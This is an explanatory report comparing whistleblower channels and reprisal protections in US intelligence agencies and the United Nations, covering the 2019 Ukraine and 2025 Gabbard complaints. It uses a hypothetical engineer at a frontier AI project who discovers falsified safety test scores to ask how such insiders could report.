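# Whistleblower Protection in US Intelligence Agencies and the United Nations, and What It Means for a Frontier AI Project

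## What must a reporting channel do for someone inside a secret or international project?

Whistleblower protection is the body of law and internal policy that lets insiders report wrongdoing or danger in their organisation to someone able to act on it, and shields them from punishment for doing so. In many countries, whistleblowers can rely on a national statute and, if their employer retaliates, on a national court. Staff of the US intelligence agencies and the United Nations mostly cannot, and each group has its own system. A frontier AI project is an organisation that builds the most capable AI models, whether a company, a government programme or a joint body of several states. If a government ran one in secret, or several governments ran one together, these two systems would be the nearest existing guide to how its staff could report misconduct.

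Suppose an engineer works on such a project. Before each new model goes into use, her team tests whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. She compares the raw test logs with the summary sent to the project's leaders and finds that somebody changed the scores, so that a model that failed appears to have passed. The model is already in use, and she needs to know whom she may lawfully tell.

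Suppose first that the project is a US intelligence programme. Her logs would then probably be classified information, which officials must by executive order keep secret for the sake of national defence or foreign relations. To see them at all she needs a security clearance, the official finding that she is eligible for access, and a "need to know" for her particular work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose head coordinates the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community, publishes a list of the people she may go to. According to ODNI's *What Is Whistleblowing?*, they are:

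- any supervisor in her chain of command, up to the head of her agency
- her agency's inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency who receives complaints and investigates them
- the Director of National Intelligence
- the inspector general for the whole intelligence community
- anyone whom these officials have designated to receive such reports

She can also report to the intelligence committees of Congress, but only through a set procedure. ODNI rules out disclosure to anyone who lacks a clearance or works outside government, so she may not tell a journalist, or a university biologist who could immediately see how bad the result was.

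Now suppose the project is an international body with the UN's rules. Under the United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), she has a duty to report breaches of the organisation's rules and a right to protection when she does. She can go to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which investigates misconduct, to the head of her department or to the head of human resources. The policy also protects reports to outsiders in narrow circumstances, for instance when a report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and she has grounds to expect retaliation from the person she should tell. The UN replaced this policy with a revised version in November 2017. *Whistleblower protection at the United Nations* (Maslen, 2021), a review for Transparency International, describes the same structure in the revised policy, which now also covers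 individual contractors and consultants. A new AI body would not inherit any of these rules automatically. Maslen notes that even within the UN system, agencies have different rules on whom to tell.

### Why insiders matter, and who has proposed such projects

Outsiders see only what a developer chooses to show them about an unreleased model. They cannot run the model, read its test logs or watch how staff use it, so they can hardly tell a forged summary from an honest one.

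Some of the evidence that oversight depends on insiders comes from AI companies. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading AI companies. One former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and others described executives who shut down their own researchers' calls for tighter security. This testimony is anonymous, and Harris and Harris want the government more closely involved, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In the UN system, whistleblowers uncover more fraud and corruption than all other detection measures combined, according to a 2016 study by Bartsiotas and Achamkulangare that Maslen quotes. A frontier AI project would, if anything, likely depend on insiders more, because an auditor can trace fraud through invoices, while only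 a handful of colleagues may be able to tell that someone has altered a capability test.

Private companies have led the development of frontier models, but several people and bodies have proposed moving the work into a national project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a government-backed project might run, and listed oversight among its unsolved problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an internal audit in addition to standard government oversight, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage risk. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that a technology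 this dangerous should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. Others reject the idea, including Adam Thierer, who treats such calls as the latest version of an argument that returns with every major technology in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026).

Joint projects also have advocates. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for one and sketches a preferred design, modelled on Intelsat, the international venture that built the first global satellite communications network. In Forethought's summary, the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. One of the four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is a US-led partnership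 of allied governments and companies. The news outlet Euractiv reported in July 2024 that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

Some of these designs could fall under both US and international rules. In an American-led joint project, the engineer might hold both a US clearance and an international contract, and somebody would have to decide which rules governed her report.

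### What counts as whistleblowing

A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and manner meet the legal conditions for protection. ODNI lists what such a report can cover: violations of law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The UN policy covers breaches of staff obligations, and also wrongdoing by anyone if it would be manifestly harmful to the organisation. Under both systems the engineer needs a reasonable belief, but she doesn't have to be right. The UN also requires her to act in good faith, supply some information or evidence, and report within six years of learning of the misconduct. It doesn't protect the spreading of rumours, and it treats a deliberately false report as misconduct.

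The altered scores would very likely qualify under both. If a rule required the test, whoever changed the results broke that rule. Otherwise, she would have to argue abuse of authority or danger to the public, which are vaguer categories. Staff on a project with few written rules about testing therefore have a weaker claim to protection, even when the conduct they report is just as bad.

If she sent the same logs to a newspaper, she would be leaking, even if every line were genuine, because the distinction here depends on who receives them. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that US protection does not extend to people who disclose classified information to the media or a foreign government. ODNI warns of administrative, civil or criminal penalties. The UN distinguishes whistleblowers from leakers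 slightly differently, since a report to the press could in principle fall within its narrow exception for outside reporting.

If instead nobody touched the scores and she simply thinks the pass mark is too lenient, her complaint is dissent over policy. ODNI does not count policy disputes or management disagreements as whistleblowing. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* let staff express dissent on controversial matters, but only respectfully and through designated internal channels. The standards also call for staff to defend decisions once their superiors have made them.

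This boundary will be especially awkward for AI, because many arguments about safety are about how much risk to accept. The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, defines it more carefully for ordinary civil servants. A complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger. The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reach the same conclusion. Under that test, a complaint about a lenient pass mark might qualify if the mark exposed the public to an identifiable danger, but not if the employee merely thought it unwise. The statute does not cover intelligence employees, but ODNI uses nearly the same list of wrongdoing, so the reasoning is at least a guide.

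Personal grievances are a separate category. Neha Dubey, in a note for a federation of UN staff associations, describes them as matters of personal interest that do not affect the wider organisation. If a manager passes the engineer over for promotion because he prefers a friend, she has a grievance. If he does it because she reported the altered scores, she has suffered reprisal (UN texts call it retaliation), which is punishment for a protected disclosure. The UN's definition covers any direct or indirect detrimental action recommended, threatened or taken to punish, intimidate or injure the person who reported. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* lists demotion, transfer, a changed performance evaluation, an order to undergo psychiatric testing and action against a person's security clearance. For intelligence staff the clearance may well matter most, because an engineer who loses it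 can no longer open the files she works on, whatever her contract says.

### Why ordinary employment law does not reach them

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most US federal employees, but Congress excluded the intelligence community. The US Code lists seven excluded agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The President can add any executive agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the disputed personnel action.

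Intelligence staff are treated separately because their work is secret. An ordinary civil servant may take unclassified evidence of wrongdoing to anyone, including the press, unless a law specifically forbids it. Intelligence staff cannot have that freedom because nearly every document they handle is classified, so they have a short list of cleared recipients instead.

The engineer's protection would therefore depend partly on where the government put its AI project. Suppose Congress placed it in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and hired her as a federal employee. She would start out under the ordinary law, but the President may also exclude particular positions if he finds this necessary for "good administration". In any case, classification would limit whom she could tell. She could take classified evidence to an inspector general, to the Special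 Counsel (the federal office that handles civil servants' whistleblowing complaints), to an official designated for the purpose or, within limits, to Congress. If she worked for a contractor, as many AI engineers presumably would, different provisions would apply.

The UN engineer faces a different obstacle. She is an international civil servant, which means she owes her duties to the organisation that employs her and not to a government. The Standards of conduct forbid such staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, even one that has lent them to the organisation. To keep the UN independent, its member states also exempted it from their courts. The *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities* (United Nations, 1946) gives it immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it waives that immunity, so if her managers dismissed her, she ordinarily could not sue in the country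 where she worked. The same convention obliges the UN to provide other ways of settling disputes. Staff can use two internal employment courts, the UN Dispute Tribunal and the UN Appeals Tribunal.

Immunity affects access to evidence as well as the whistleblower's job. The convention makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, so a national prosecutor could not seize the test logs. Maslen adds that no world parliament oversees international organisations, and that their leaders decide whether to refer a matter to national authorities. The founders of an international AI organisation would need their own treaty or agreement, and could grant it narrower immunity.

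DeVine points out that US courts cannot review how an intelligence agency handles a complaint under the statutory procedure for reporting to Congress. The contrast between an American engineer who has courts but no audience and a UN counterpart who has an audience but no courts is therefore too simple.

### Four tests for a channel

The engineer needs four things from a reporting channel beyond a hotline number, and we can test both the US and UN systems against each.

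*Access* means that someone can lawfully receive the report. In a secret programme that person must have the right clearance, and it helps a good deal if they can understand a capability test.

*Passage* is about whether the report arrives intact and in time. Intermediaries can prevent this. In the American system, the most serious complaints normally go through the head of the agency on their way to Congress, and that person may be the one who wanted the model in use. Delay is also a danger. One of the UN's conditions for going outside the organisation is that it has failed to tell the reporter in writing, within six months, where the matter stands. That wait may be tolerable for an accounting fraud, but it could be far too long for a model that is already in use and can help someone make a weapon.

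*Protection* means that the reporter keeps her job, her clearance and, if she wants it, her anonymity. *Correction* means that someone acts on the report, for example by rerunning the test, withdrawing the model or disciplining whoever changed the scores. ODNI describes its authorised recipients as people who can correct the wrongdoing, but that doesn't guarantee that they will.

A channel can give employees a way to report without protecting them from reprisal. US intelligence employees gained a statutory route for complaints to Congress in 1998, but they had no specific protection from reprisal until a presidential directive of 2012.

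Protection comes third in this list, but it probably affects the engineer's decision first, because she will think about her job before she picks up the phone. DeVine similarly suggests that staff who trust the system are arguably more likely to use the channels that keep classified information safe. Without that trust, they may stay silent or take what they know elsewhere.

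## How does a US intelligence employee's complaint reach Congress, and how has it been stopped?

A complaint's route to the House and Senate intelligence committees matters most when the wrongdoing reaches the top of the executive branch. Congress created this route in 1998 with the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. DeVine recounts that lawmakers declared that Congress has a "need to know" of wrongdoing inside the executive branch, and worried that fear of reprisal kept staff quiet. To protect secrets, they sent each complaint through an inspector general and then through the head of the agency, even when the complaint is about that person.

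### The procedure, step by step

Three statutes now contain versions of the procedure. One covers the CIA, and another covers several other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI. The third, section 3033 of title 50 of the US Code, covers complaints to the inspector general of the whole intelligence community, and employees of all 18 organisations can use it. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces the section's text as of April 2026.

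The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". Despite the name, it need not involve an emergency. The term covers:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security
- a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or the wilful withholding of a material fact
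- reprisal, or the threat of it, against someone who reported an urgent concern

The first category excludes policy disagreements, as the general rules on whistleblowing do. The problem also had to involve classified information and fall under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) until Congress dropped both conditions in December 2022.

Employees, people on loan to an intelligence agency and contractors can all use the procedure. Since December 2024 former employees can too, if the complaint relates to their time in the job. The complaint must be in writing, but if that isn't feasible the inspector general has to write down a spoken one. These are the time limits that follow:

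| Step | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector general judges whether the complaint appears credible | 14 days | The employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress |
| The Director forwards a credible complaint to the committees, with any comments | 7 days | The Director receives it |
| The inspector general tells the employee of each action on the complaint | 3 days | The action |
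| The Director gives security direction to an employee who wants to contact the committees herself | None | None |

If everyone meets the deadlines, a credible complaint reaches Congress about three weeks after the employee confirms that she wants it to go there. Before December 2024, the 14 days ran from the day the inspector general received the complaint, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still describes that old rule. The change gives an inspector general time to gather evidence before the 14 days begin. But an employee who relies on the summary and never confirms her intent could keep waiting without knowing that the 14 days haven't started.

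The Director can delay the complaint before the inspector general has judged it. The inspector general works under the Director's "general supervision", and the Director may forbid an investigation to protect vital national security interests but must explain the decision to the committees within seven days.

A more ordinary obstacle is access to records. The law entitles the inspector general to see everything relevant, however secret, but the office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the Director's office, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). It often has to request them from staff who work closely with, or even for, the people under investigation, which it describes as "creating opportunities for concealment or obstruction". The office reported substantive delays in getting information between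 October 2025 and March 2026, and expects such delays to keep affecting urgent-concern cases, which it has only two weeks to assess.

The statute requires the Director to forward a credible complaint within seven days, but if the Director doesn't, the employee can't ask a judge to enforce the deadline because there is no court review. Under the other two statutes, DeVine explains, an agency head who sees that a complaint would create a conflict of interest returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to Congress through the DNI or, for the four military intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Defense. Section 3033 has no such clause for a complaint about the DNI.

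A complaint is easiest to delay at the last step, when the employee takes it to the committees herself. She may do this if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or passes it on inaccurately. She must first send the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to contact the committees. She must then obtain and follow the Director's security direction, which explains how to pass the classified material to Congress safely. This requirement is reasonable, because a top-secret report should not be sent by ordinary email. But the Director has no deadline for replying, so he or she can stop the complaint by not responding.

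Congress can still learn from the employee or the inspector general that a complaint exists while the Director is holding it. The employee may tell a member or staffer of either committee that she has filed a complaint and on what date, but not what it contains. The inspector general must immediately notify the committees of certain problems, such as a dispute with the Director that the two cannot resolve.

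### How often complaints get through

Few employees have used the procedure. According to a 2009 inspector general's report, they made ten complaints in the law's first ten years. Complaints have since become more frequent, and the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven in the six months to March 2026. These are still a small part of its work, as its hotline opened 318 complaints of all kinds in the same period.

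None of the seven complaints had reached Congress by the end of March. The inspector general found that three were not urgent concerns and that two came from people the procedure did not cover. An employee withdrew another, and one was still open. Some of these outcomes look unremarkable. One of the three rejected complaints was about the handling of an employment discrimination case, a personal grievance that falls under a different legal system. One of the ineligible complainants worked for an employer outside the intelligence community, and the office passed that person's fraud allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

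The other two rejections raise a harder problem. In one, an employee alleged that a colleague had ordered the collection of intelligence on Americans. The inspector general ruled that this was not an urgent concern, mostly for reasons of evidence: witnesses contradicted the complainant, no records supported the claim, and no collection had taken place. The other complaint alleged abuse of authority, and the inspector general called it largely speculation about motives. More evidence arrived after the 14-day review, and the office said it might look into the matter under its other powers.

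These reasons would normally count against a complaint's credibility rather than its urgency. In the office's chart of the procedure, an employee whose complaint is urgent but not credible may still go to the committees with security direction, but if the complaint is not urgent, the procedure ends. An inspector general who calls a complaint "not urgent" because the evidence is weak therefore also closes the direct route to Congress.

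Congress probably didn't intend this. DeVine reads the 1998 Act as letting employees who protect the secrets inform the committees even when officials decide the matter is not an urgent concern. Directors used to have such complaints sent on anyway, which fits that reading. Three rejections are too few to establish a pattern, and the published summaries don't show whether any of these employees still wanted to go to Congress. But the chart sets out a narrower route than DeVine describes.

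### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The most famous complaint under the procedure was about President Donald Trump. On 12 August 2019 a member of the intelligence community reported that Trump had used a 25 July phone call to press Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and his son. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, took the full 14 days allowed and on 26 August told Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, that the complaint appeared credible and was an urgent concern.

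Besides finding the complaint credible, Atkinson had to show that a President's phone call related to an intelligence activity, which was harder because the connection was far from obvious. He argued that the intelligence community's work included protecting elections from foreign interference. The community had created a post for election threats only days before the call. Two executive orders also supported his argument, one on guarding against hostile intelligence activities and one on foreign interference in elections. If the President was inviting a foreign government to interfere, the complaint fell within the intelligence community's work.

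Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint. Instead he asked the White House Counsel's Office whether the call was covered by executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress. The President's lawyers replied that the privilege covered much of the complaint. Maguire's office also asked the Justice Department for a legal opinion. The department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), dated 3 September, concluded that the alleged conduct did not relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority, and that Maguire therefore had no duty to send the complaint to Congress. The department referred the complaint to its own Criminal Division, which found no campaign finance violation and closed the matter the same month.

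This reading had some basis in the statute, which ties an urgent concern to intelligence activities, and a law about intelligence agencies is an odd way to investigate a President's diplomacy. The problem was that Congress had given the first judgement to an inspector general, and the executive branch's lawyers overruled him at the request of the office holding the complaint. Maguire conceded to Congress that he had departed from past practice, and called the circumstances unprecedented. In October nearly 70 inspectors general from across the government asked the department to withdraw or change its opinion, warning that it would discourage other whistleblowers.

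By then the complaint was public. Atkinson had used the provision on serious disputes to notify the committees, so Congress knew in September that a complaint existed and that Maguire was withholding it. On 25 September the White House released its record of the phone call, and Maguire forwarded the complaint the same day, 44 days after the whistleblower filed it. The public could read it the next day. The House of Representatives impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump told Congress that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson and was removing him. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put Atkinson on leave immediately.

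The complaint reached Congress about three weeks after the statutory deadline. It got there in large part because Atkinson, who lost his job a few months later, was willing to tell Congress about the dispute.

Congress then changed the parts of the law that had failed. Since March 2022 the inspector general has had "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so a Justice Department opinion should no longer settle the question. Amendments from December 2022 require the President to give the committees "detailed and case-specific reasons" before he removes the inspector general. They also bar him from putting the inspector general on leave during the 30-day notice period unless he formally determines that the inspector general's presence at work poses a threat. Congress did not set a deadline for security direction or resolve how far executive privilege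 reaches, and both gaps mattered in the next big case.

### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025 the inspector general's office received a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. Little of its content is public. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, outlined the complaint based on a letter that Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, sent to the committees on 2 February 2026. The whistleblower alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes", and that an intelligence agency's lawyer had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

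Tamara Johnson, then the acting inspector general, decided that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true. At first she could not tell whether it was credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she wrote that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible and that she could not assess the allegation about the unreported crime.

Those findings decided which route the complaint would take. If Johnson had found it credible, Gabbard would have had seven days to forward it. Because Johnson could not tell whether it was credible, the whistleblower had to use the direct route and wait for Gabbard's security direction, which had no deadline.

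The whistleblower still wanted to go to Congress. From June on, the inspector general's office asked Gabbard's office at least once a month how to send the complaint securely. The Senate confirmed Fox as inspector general in October, and Gabbard's general counsel told him "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay. Fox kept asking. When he met Gabbard in December, she said she had not known about the problem and promised to provide the instructions as soon as practicable.

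Gabbard's fuller explanation, which also comes from Fox's letter, was that her acting general counsel at the time, Charles Newman, "had never informed" her of the outstanding requirement. Two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, repeated her explanation in a letter that Warner's office published (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

On 2 February, The Wall Street Journal revealed that the complaint existed. The Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of the two intelligence committees, saw a heavily redacted copy that day, according to Warner and Himes, or the next day, according to Bertrand. When members of the group asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted version "due to the assertion of executive privilege".

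Warner and Himes called the claim of executive privilege unprecedented for an intelligence report, a type of document the agencies routinely share with the committees. The privilege normally protects the deliberations of the President and his senior advisers. Press reports had linked the underlying intelligence to an intercepted conversation about Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law. The two lawmakers could not confirm this but argued that, if it was true, the claim had no basis because Kushner was not a senior official. They asked whether the President had asserted the privilege himself and, if not, who had.

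Published accounts put the delay at either eight or nine months. Warner and Himes count "over nine months" from the complaint's filing in May 2025 to their access on 2 February 2026, which is strictly possible only if the whistleblower filed on 1 May. A complaint filed at the end of May would have waited just over eight months. Roughly eight months also passed between Johnson's memo of 9 June and their access, and during that time the whistleblower was waiting only for Gabbard.

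Neither figure covers the whole wait, because the access in February did not give the whistleblower what the law provides for. The Gang of Eight is much smaller than the two committees, and reading a redacted document is different from questioning its author. On 3 February the whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said he still had no guidance on how to approach the full committees. Three weeks later Warner and Himes wrote that Gabbard had not provided it.

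Gabbard's defenders have some valid points. Fox described the intelligence report as the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. He wrote that officials would normally brief such material only to the Gang of Eight, and only orally. Johnson had also rejected one of the two allegations. And Gabbard may really not have known, since her lawyers could have failed to pass the requests on to her.

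Still, none of this explains the length of the delay very well. Security direction exists to handle difficult classification, and an employee has a right to it whether or not the inspector general believes the complaint. By December the requests had been arriving for about six months, and by late February Gabbard had known about them for at least two months. The public record doesn't show whether she meant to suppress the complaint. But the statute set no deadline for giving security direction, so even by her account, lawyers for the official accused in the complaint were able to hold it up for half a year without missing one.

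The 2019 complaint moved much faster. Atkinson had found it both credible and urgent, so within days Maguire was clearly late in sending it to Congress, and Atkinson had a definite dispute to report to the committees. In 2025 the inspector general's office had only an unanswered request, which it repeated every month. In both cases lawmakers received the complaint only after its existence had become public.

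Gabbard no longer holds the post. Bill Pulte was due to start as acting DNI on 19 June 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill*. Days later, Warner and Himes warned against using the temporary appointment to make lasting decisions on staffing or declassification, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* (2026). Whoever holds the post has the duty to give security direction, so if the whistleblower was still waiting for it in June, the task passed to Pulte.

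### Dismissals of inspectors general

Every version of the procedure begins with an inspector general, and the people in those posts have become easier to replace in practice, whatever the statutes require. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law demands. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone. By June 2026 the total was nearly 20, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, and the administration had also put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government. Most of those dismissed worked outside the intelligence agencies. The effect on intelligence whistleblowers is therefore indirect, but an inspector general deciding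 whether to report a dispute with the Director, as Atkinson did, now has more reason to think about what happened to him. (Punishment of the whistleblowers themselves is a separate matter with its own law.)

### A seven-day deadline for security direction

The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed a direct response to the Gabbard case. Section 306 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Director seven days from the day an employee submits the statement of her complaint to provide security direction. If the Director missed the deadline, the employee could contact the committees without that direction.

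At present, a Director who does not answer keeps the complaint from Congress. Under section 306, the complaint could go to Congress without an answer, and the Director would lose the chance to say how it is sent. If the section had applied in 2025 and the whistleblower had submitted the required statement on 9 June, the day of Johnson's second memo, they could have gone to the committees from 17 June.

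However, the proposal would change only the statutes for the CIA and for the intelligence community's inspector general. It would not change the parallel procedure in the U.S. Code for staff who report through other inspectors general, such as the National Security Agency's. Those employees could benefit from the deadline by going to the intelligence community's inspector general instead, if they knew to do so.

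An employee who received no direction would also still have to protect the classified material. She might have the right to contact the committees but no secure way to send them the documents, and would then depend on committee staff to arrange one. A Director could also meet the deadline with instructions so narrow that they achieved little. Section 306 would not affect redactions or claims of executive privilege, which in February 2026 kept the Gang of Eight from seeing the underlying report even after they had received the complaint.

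The same bill would set a deadline for the Director's answer, but it would also make the lawyer who helps prepare that answer more dependent on the Director. Under section 601, the DNI would appoint the general counsel of the Director's office, whom the President now appoints with the Senate's consent. Gabbard's explanation of the delay and Fox's account of it both involve the general counsel's office.

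Senator Ron Wyden, a Democratic member of the committee, objected that the bill drops other protections for whistleblowers. Section 306 is the only section whose title mentions whistleblowers. Its deadline would still help someone in the position of the 2025 whistleblower, but Wyden's objection suggests that the committee fixed the failure that had made the news and did not address less visible ones.

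When the bill went on the Senate's calendar on 20 May 2026, Section 306 still had to pass both chambers and get the President's signature. The intelligence provisions of 2022, 2023 and 2024 that amended these whistleblower rules mostly became law in late December, as part of the annual defence act, so a decision on Section 306 may well not come until the end of 2026.

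## What happens to US intelligence employees who are punished for reporting?

US law forbids intelligence agencies from punishing an employee for a protected disclosure, whether by dismissing her, blocking a promotion or taking away her security clearance. But the executive branch enforces this ban on itself. An employee with a reprisal claim goes first to an inspector general, and a panel of other inspectors general may then review her case. The head of the agency she accuses usually makes the final decision. Neither the President's directive nor the statutes that followed it give her a way to sue. The published figures are incomplete and some are old, but those that cover outcomes show that employees rarely win.

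### How the protections grew

The 1998 Act that gave intelligence employees a way to report to Congress did not protect those who used it. A 2010 law provided for protection in general terms but, as DeVine notes, gave agencies no standards for providing it. Because Congress repeatedly declined to extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence staff, President Barack Obama acted without Congress and issued a directive in October 2012, as Aftergood reported in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (2012).

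Obama's order was Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012). It bars managers from retaliating against an employee for a protected disclosure, either through a personnel action, such as a demotion or a bad evaluation, or by interfering with the employee's eligibility for classified information. The directive also required each agency to set up a process for reviewing reprisal claims, and it created the External Review Panel, on which three inspectors general can re-examine a claim that an agency has rejected. Under its last paragraph, the directive creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity", and a later president could cancel it without asking Congress.

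Congress wrote both bans into statute in 2014, so a president can no longer abolish them without Congress. The ban on personnel reprisals (50 U.S.C. § 3234) covers six named agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and any other unit that the President designates as mainly doing foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It excludes the FBI, whose staff have a separate law. The ban on clearance reprisals (50 U.S.C. § 3341(j)) covers executive agencies generally.

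That difference could matter to the engineer who found the altered test scores. If her AI project belonged to the Department of Energy, section 3234 probably wouldn't cover her, but section 3341(j) would. Under the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, she could complain to its inspector general that it had acted against her security clearance in reprisal. If she lost, she could appeal to the DNI or the inspector general of the intelligence community. The department could continue its case against her clearance in the meantime.

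Contractors' employees gained protection later than agency staff, when Congress extended both bans to them in January 2018. The Daily Beast had pointed out that PPD-19 did not cover contractors' employees such as Edward Snowden, who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013. A firm now breaks the law if it punishes a whistleblower because an agency official asked it to. It has a defence if the official issued a "nondiscretionary directive", an order that left the firm no choice, but the ban still applies to the official. A government AI project would presumably hire many of its engineers through companies, so many of their claims could depend on this clause.

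Amendments in 2022 broadened the bans. Threats now count as reprisal under section 3234. The statute also now protects reports of "mismanagement", not just "gross mismanagement", so it covers more than the list that ODNI publishes. Congress also made clear that a report does not lose protection because the employee made it in the normal course of her duties. Without that rule, someone who tests models for a living might be told that reporting a test that went wrong was just part of her job, not whistleblowing.

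Under a large exception in the 2014 law, neither ban applies when the head of an agency uses certain special powers of dismissal. The CIA's director, for example, can dismiss an employee after deciding that this is in the interest of the United States, and must then notify the intelligence committees within 30 days. PPD-19 was stricter and required the director to find personally that the normal legal procedures for dismissal would endanger national security.

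### A reprisal claim, step by step

Suppose the engineer works for an intelligence agency and tells its inspector general about the altered scores. Two months later her manager takes her off the testing team, and the security office revokes her clearance.

She must first show that she made a *protected disclosure*, and her report about the altered scores very likely qualifies. Under the statutes, it isn't disqualified because she first spoke to the person who changed the scores, made the report orally, or wasn't the first to report the problem.

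On the face of the text, an employee who reports directly to a congressional intelligence committee has firmer protection for her job than for her clearance. Section 3234 protects her job if she lawfully informs a member of the committee. Section 3341(j), which covers clearances, does not list such members among its recipients, but it does protect reports that follow the urgent-concern procedure. It also provides that nothing in the list authorises action against the clearance of someone who lawfully informs Congress.

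Next she needs an *adverse action*. Her transfer and the revocation of her clearance both qualify. A suspension is different because she cannot appeal it for up to a year while the agency investigates her, or longer if the head of the agency certifies that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm.

Third, she has to show that her report was a *contributing factor* in what happened, though it doesn't have to be the main reason. For ordinary civil servants, it can be enough to show that the manager knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. This rule is important because managers seldom write down that they are taking revenge.

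The agency can then defend itself by showing that it would have done the same without her report. In a clearance case, it must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Whoever decides the case must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security. Together, these rules make the defense hard to overcome. If the engineer copied logs into the wrong folder while gathering her evidence, the security office can call her a risk, and the reviewer must give that view great weight.

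The standard of proof is less clear for personnel actions. DeVine applies the preponderance test to them too, but the clause he cites is about security clearances. Section 3234 sets no standard and requires the President to follow the procedures for ordinary civil servants as far as possible, which suggests a stricter one.

Her agency's inspector general then investigates. In a clearance case, she has 90 days to appeal within the agency, and the inspector general should report the facts within 180 days, though he can extend this deadline in writing. If the agency concludes that it broke the law, it must return her, as nearly as practicable, to the position she would have had. It may also award back pay, travel costs and compensation of up to $300,000. For personnel actions under PPD-19, the inspector general recommends a remedy, which the agency head must "carefully consider".

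An employee who loses her case at her agency can ask for an *External Review Panel*. ODNI gives her 60 days from the agency's final written decision to do so. She has no right to a panel, because the inspector general of the intelligence community decides whether to convene one. The inspector general normally chairs the panel and picks two other inspectors general from a list of 11 departments and agencies, excluding the agency whose decision is in dispute. Under the U.S. Code, the panel then has 270 days to complete its review, up from 180 under PPD-19. In a clearance case, she can also appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

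A panel that agrees with the employee can only recommend that the agency reinstate her or reconsider her clearance. The agency head must give the recommendation "full consideration" and report within 90 days what he has done about it, but he can comply by reporting that he decided to do nothing. If he doesn't report, the DNI tells the President.

Even when everyone keeps to these limits, the investigation, the panel and the agency head's reply can take a total of 540 days. If the agency first suspended the employee's clearance for a year, the total is about two and a half years. The inspector general's decision on whether to convene a panel adds more time, and the statute sets no limit on it.

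### Why other federal employees can go further

Most civil servants start with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisal and can seek a remedy on their behalf. If that fails, they can take the case themselves to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency outside their department that hears both sides and can order the department to reinstate them.

| | Intelligence employees | Most other federal employees |
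|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The agency's inspector general | The Office of Special Counsel |
| Who decides | The agency, usually its head | The Merit Systems Protection Board |
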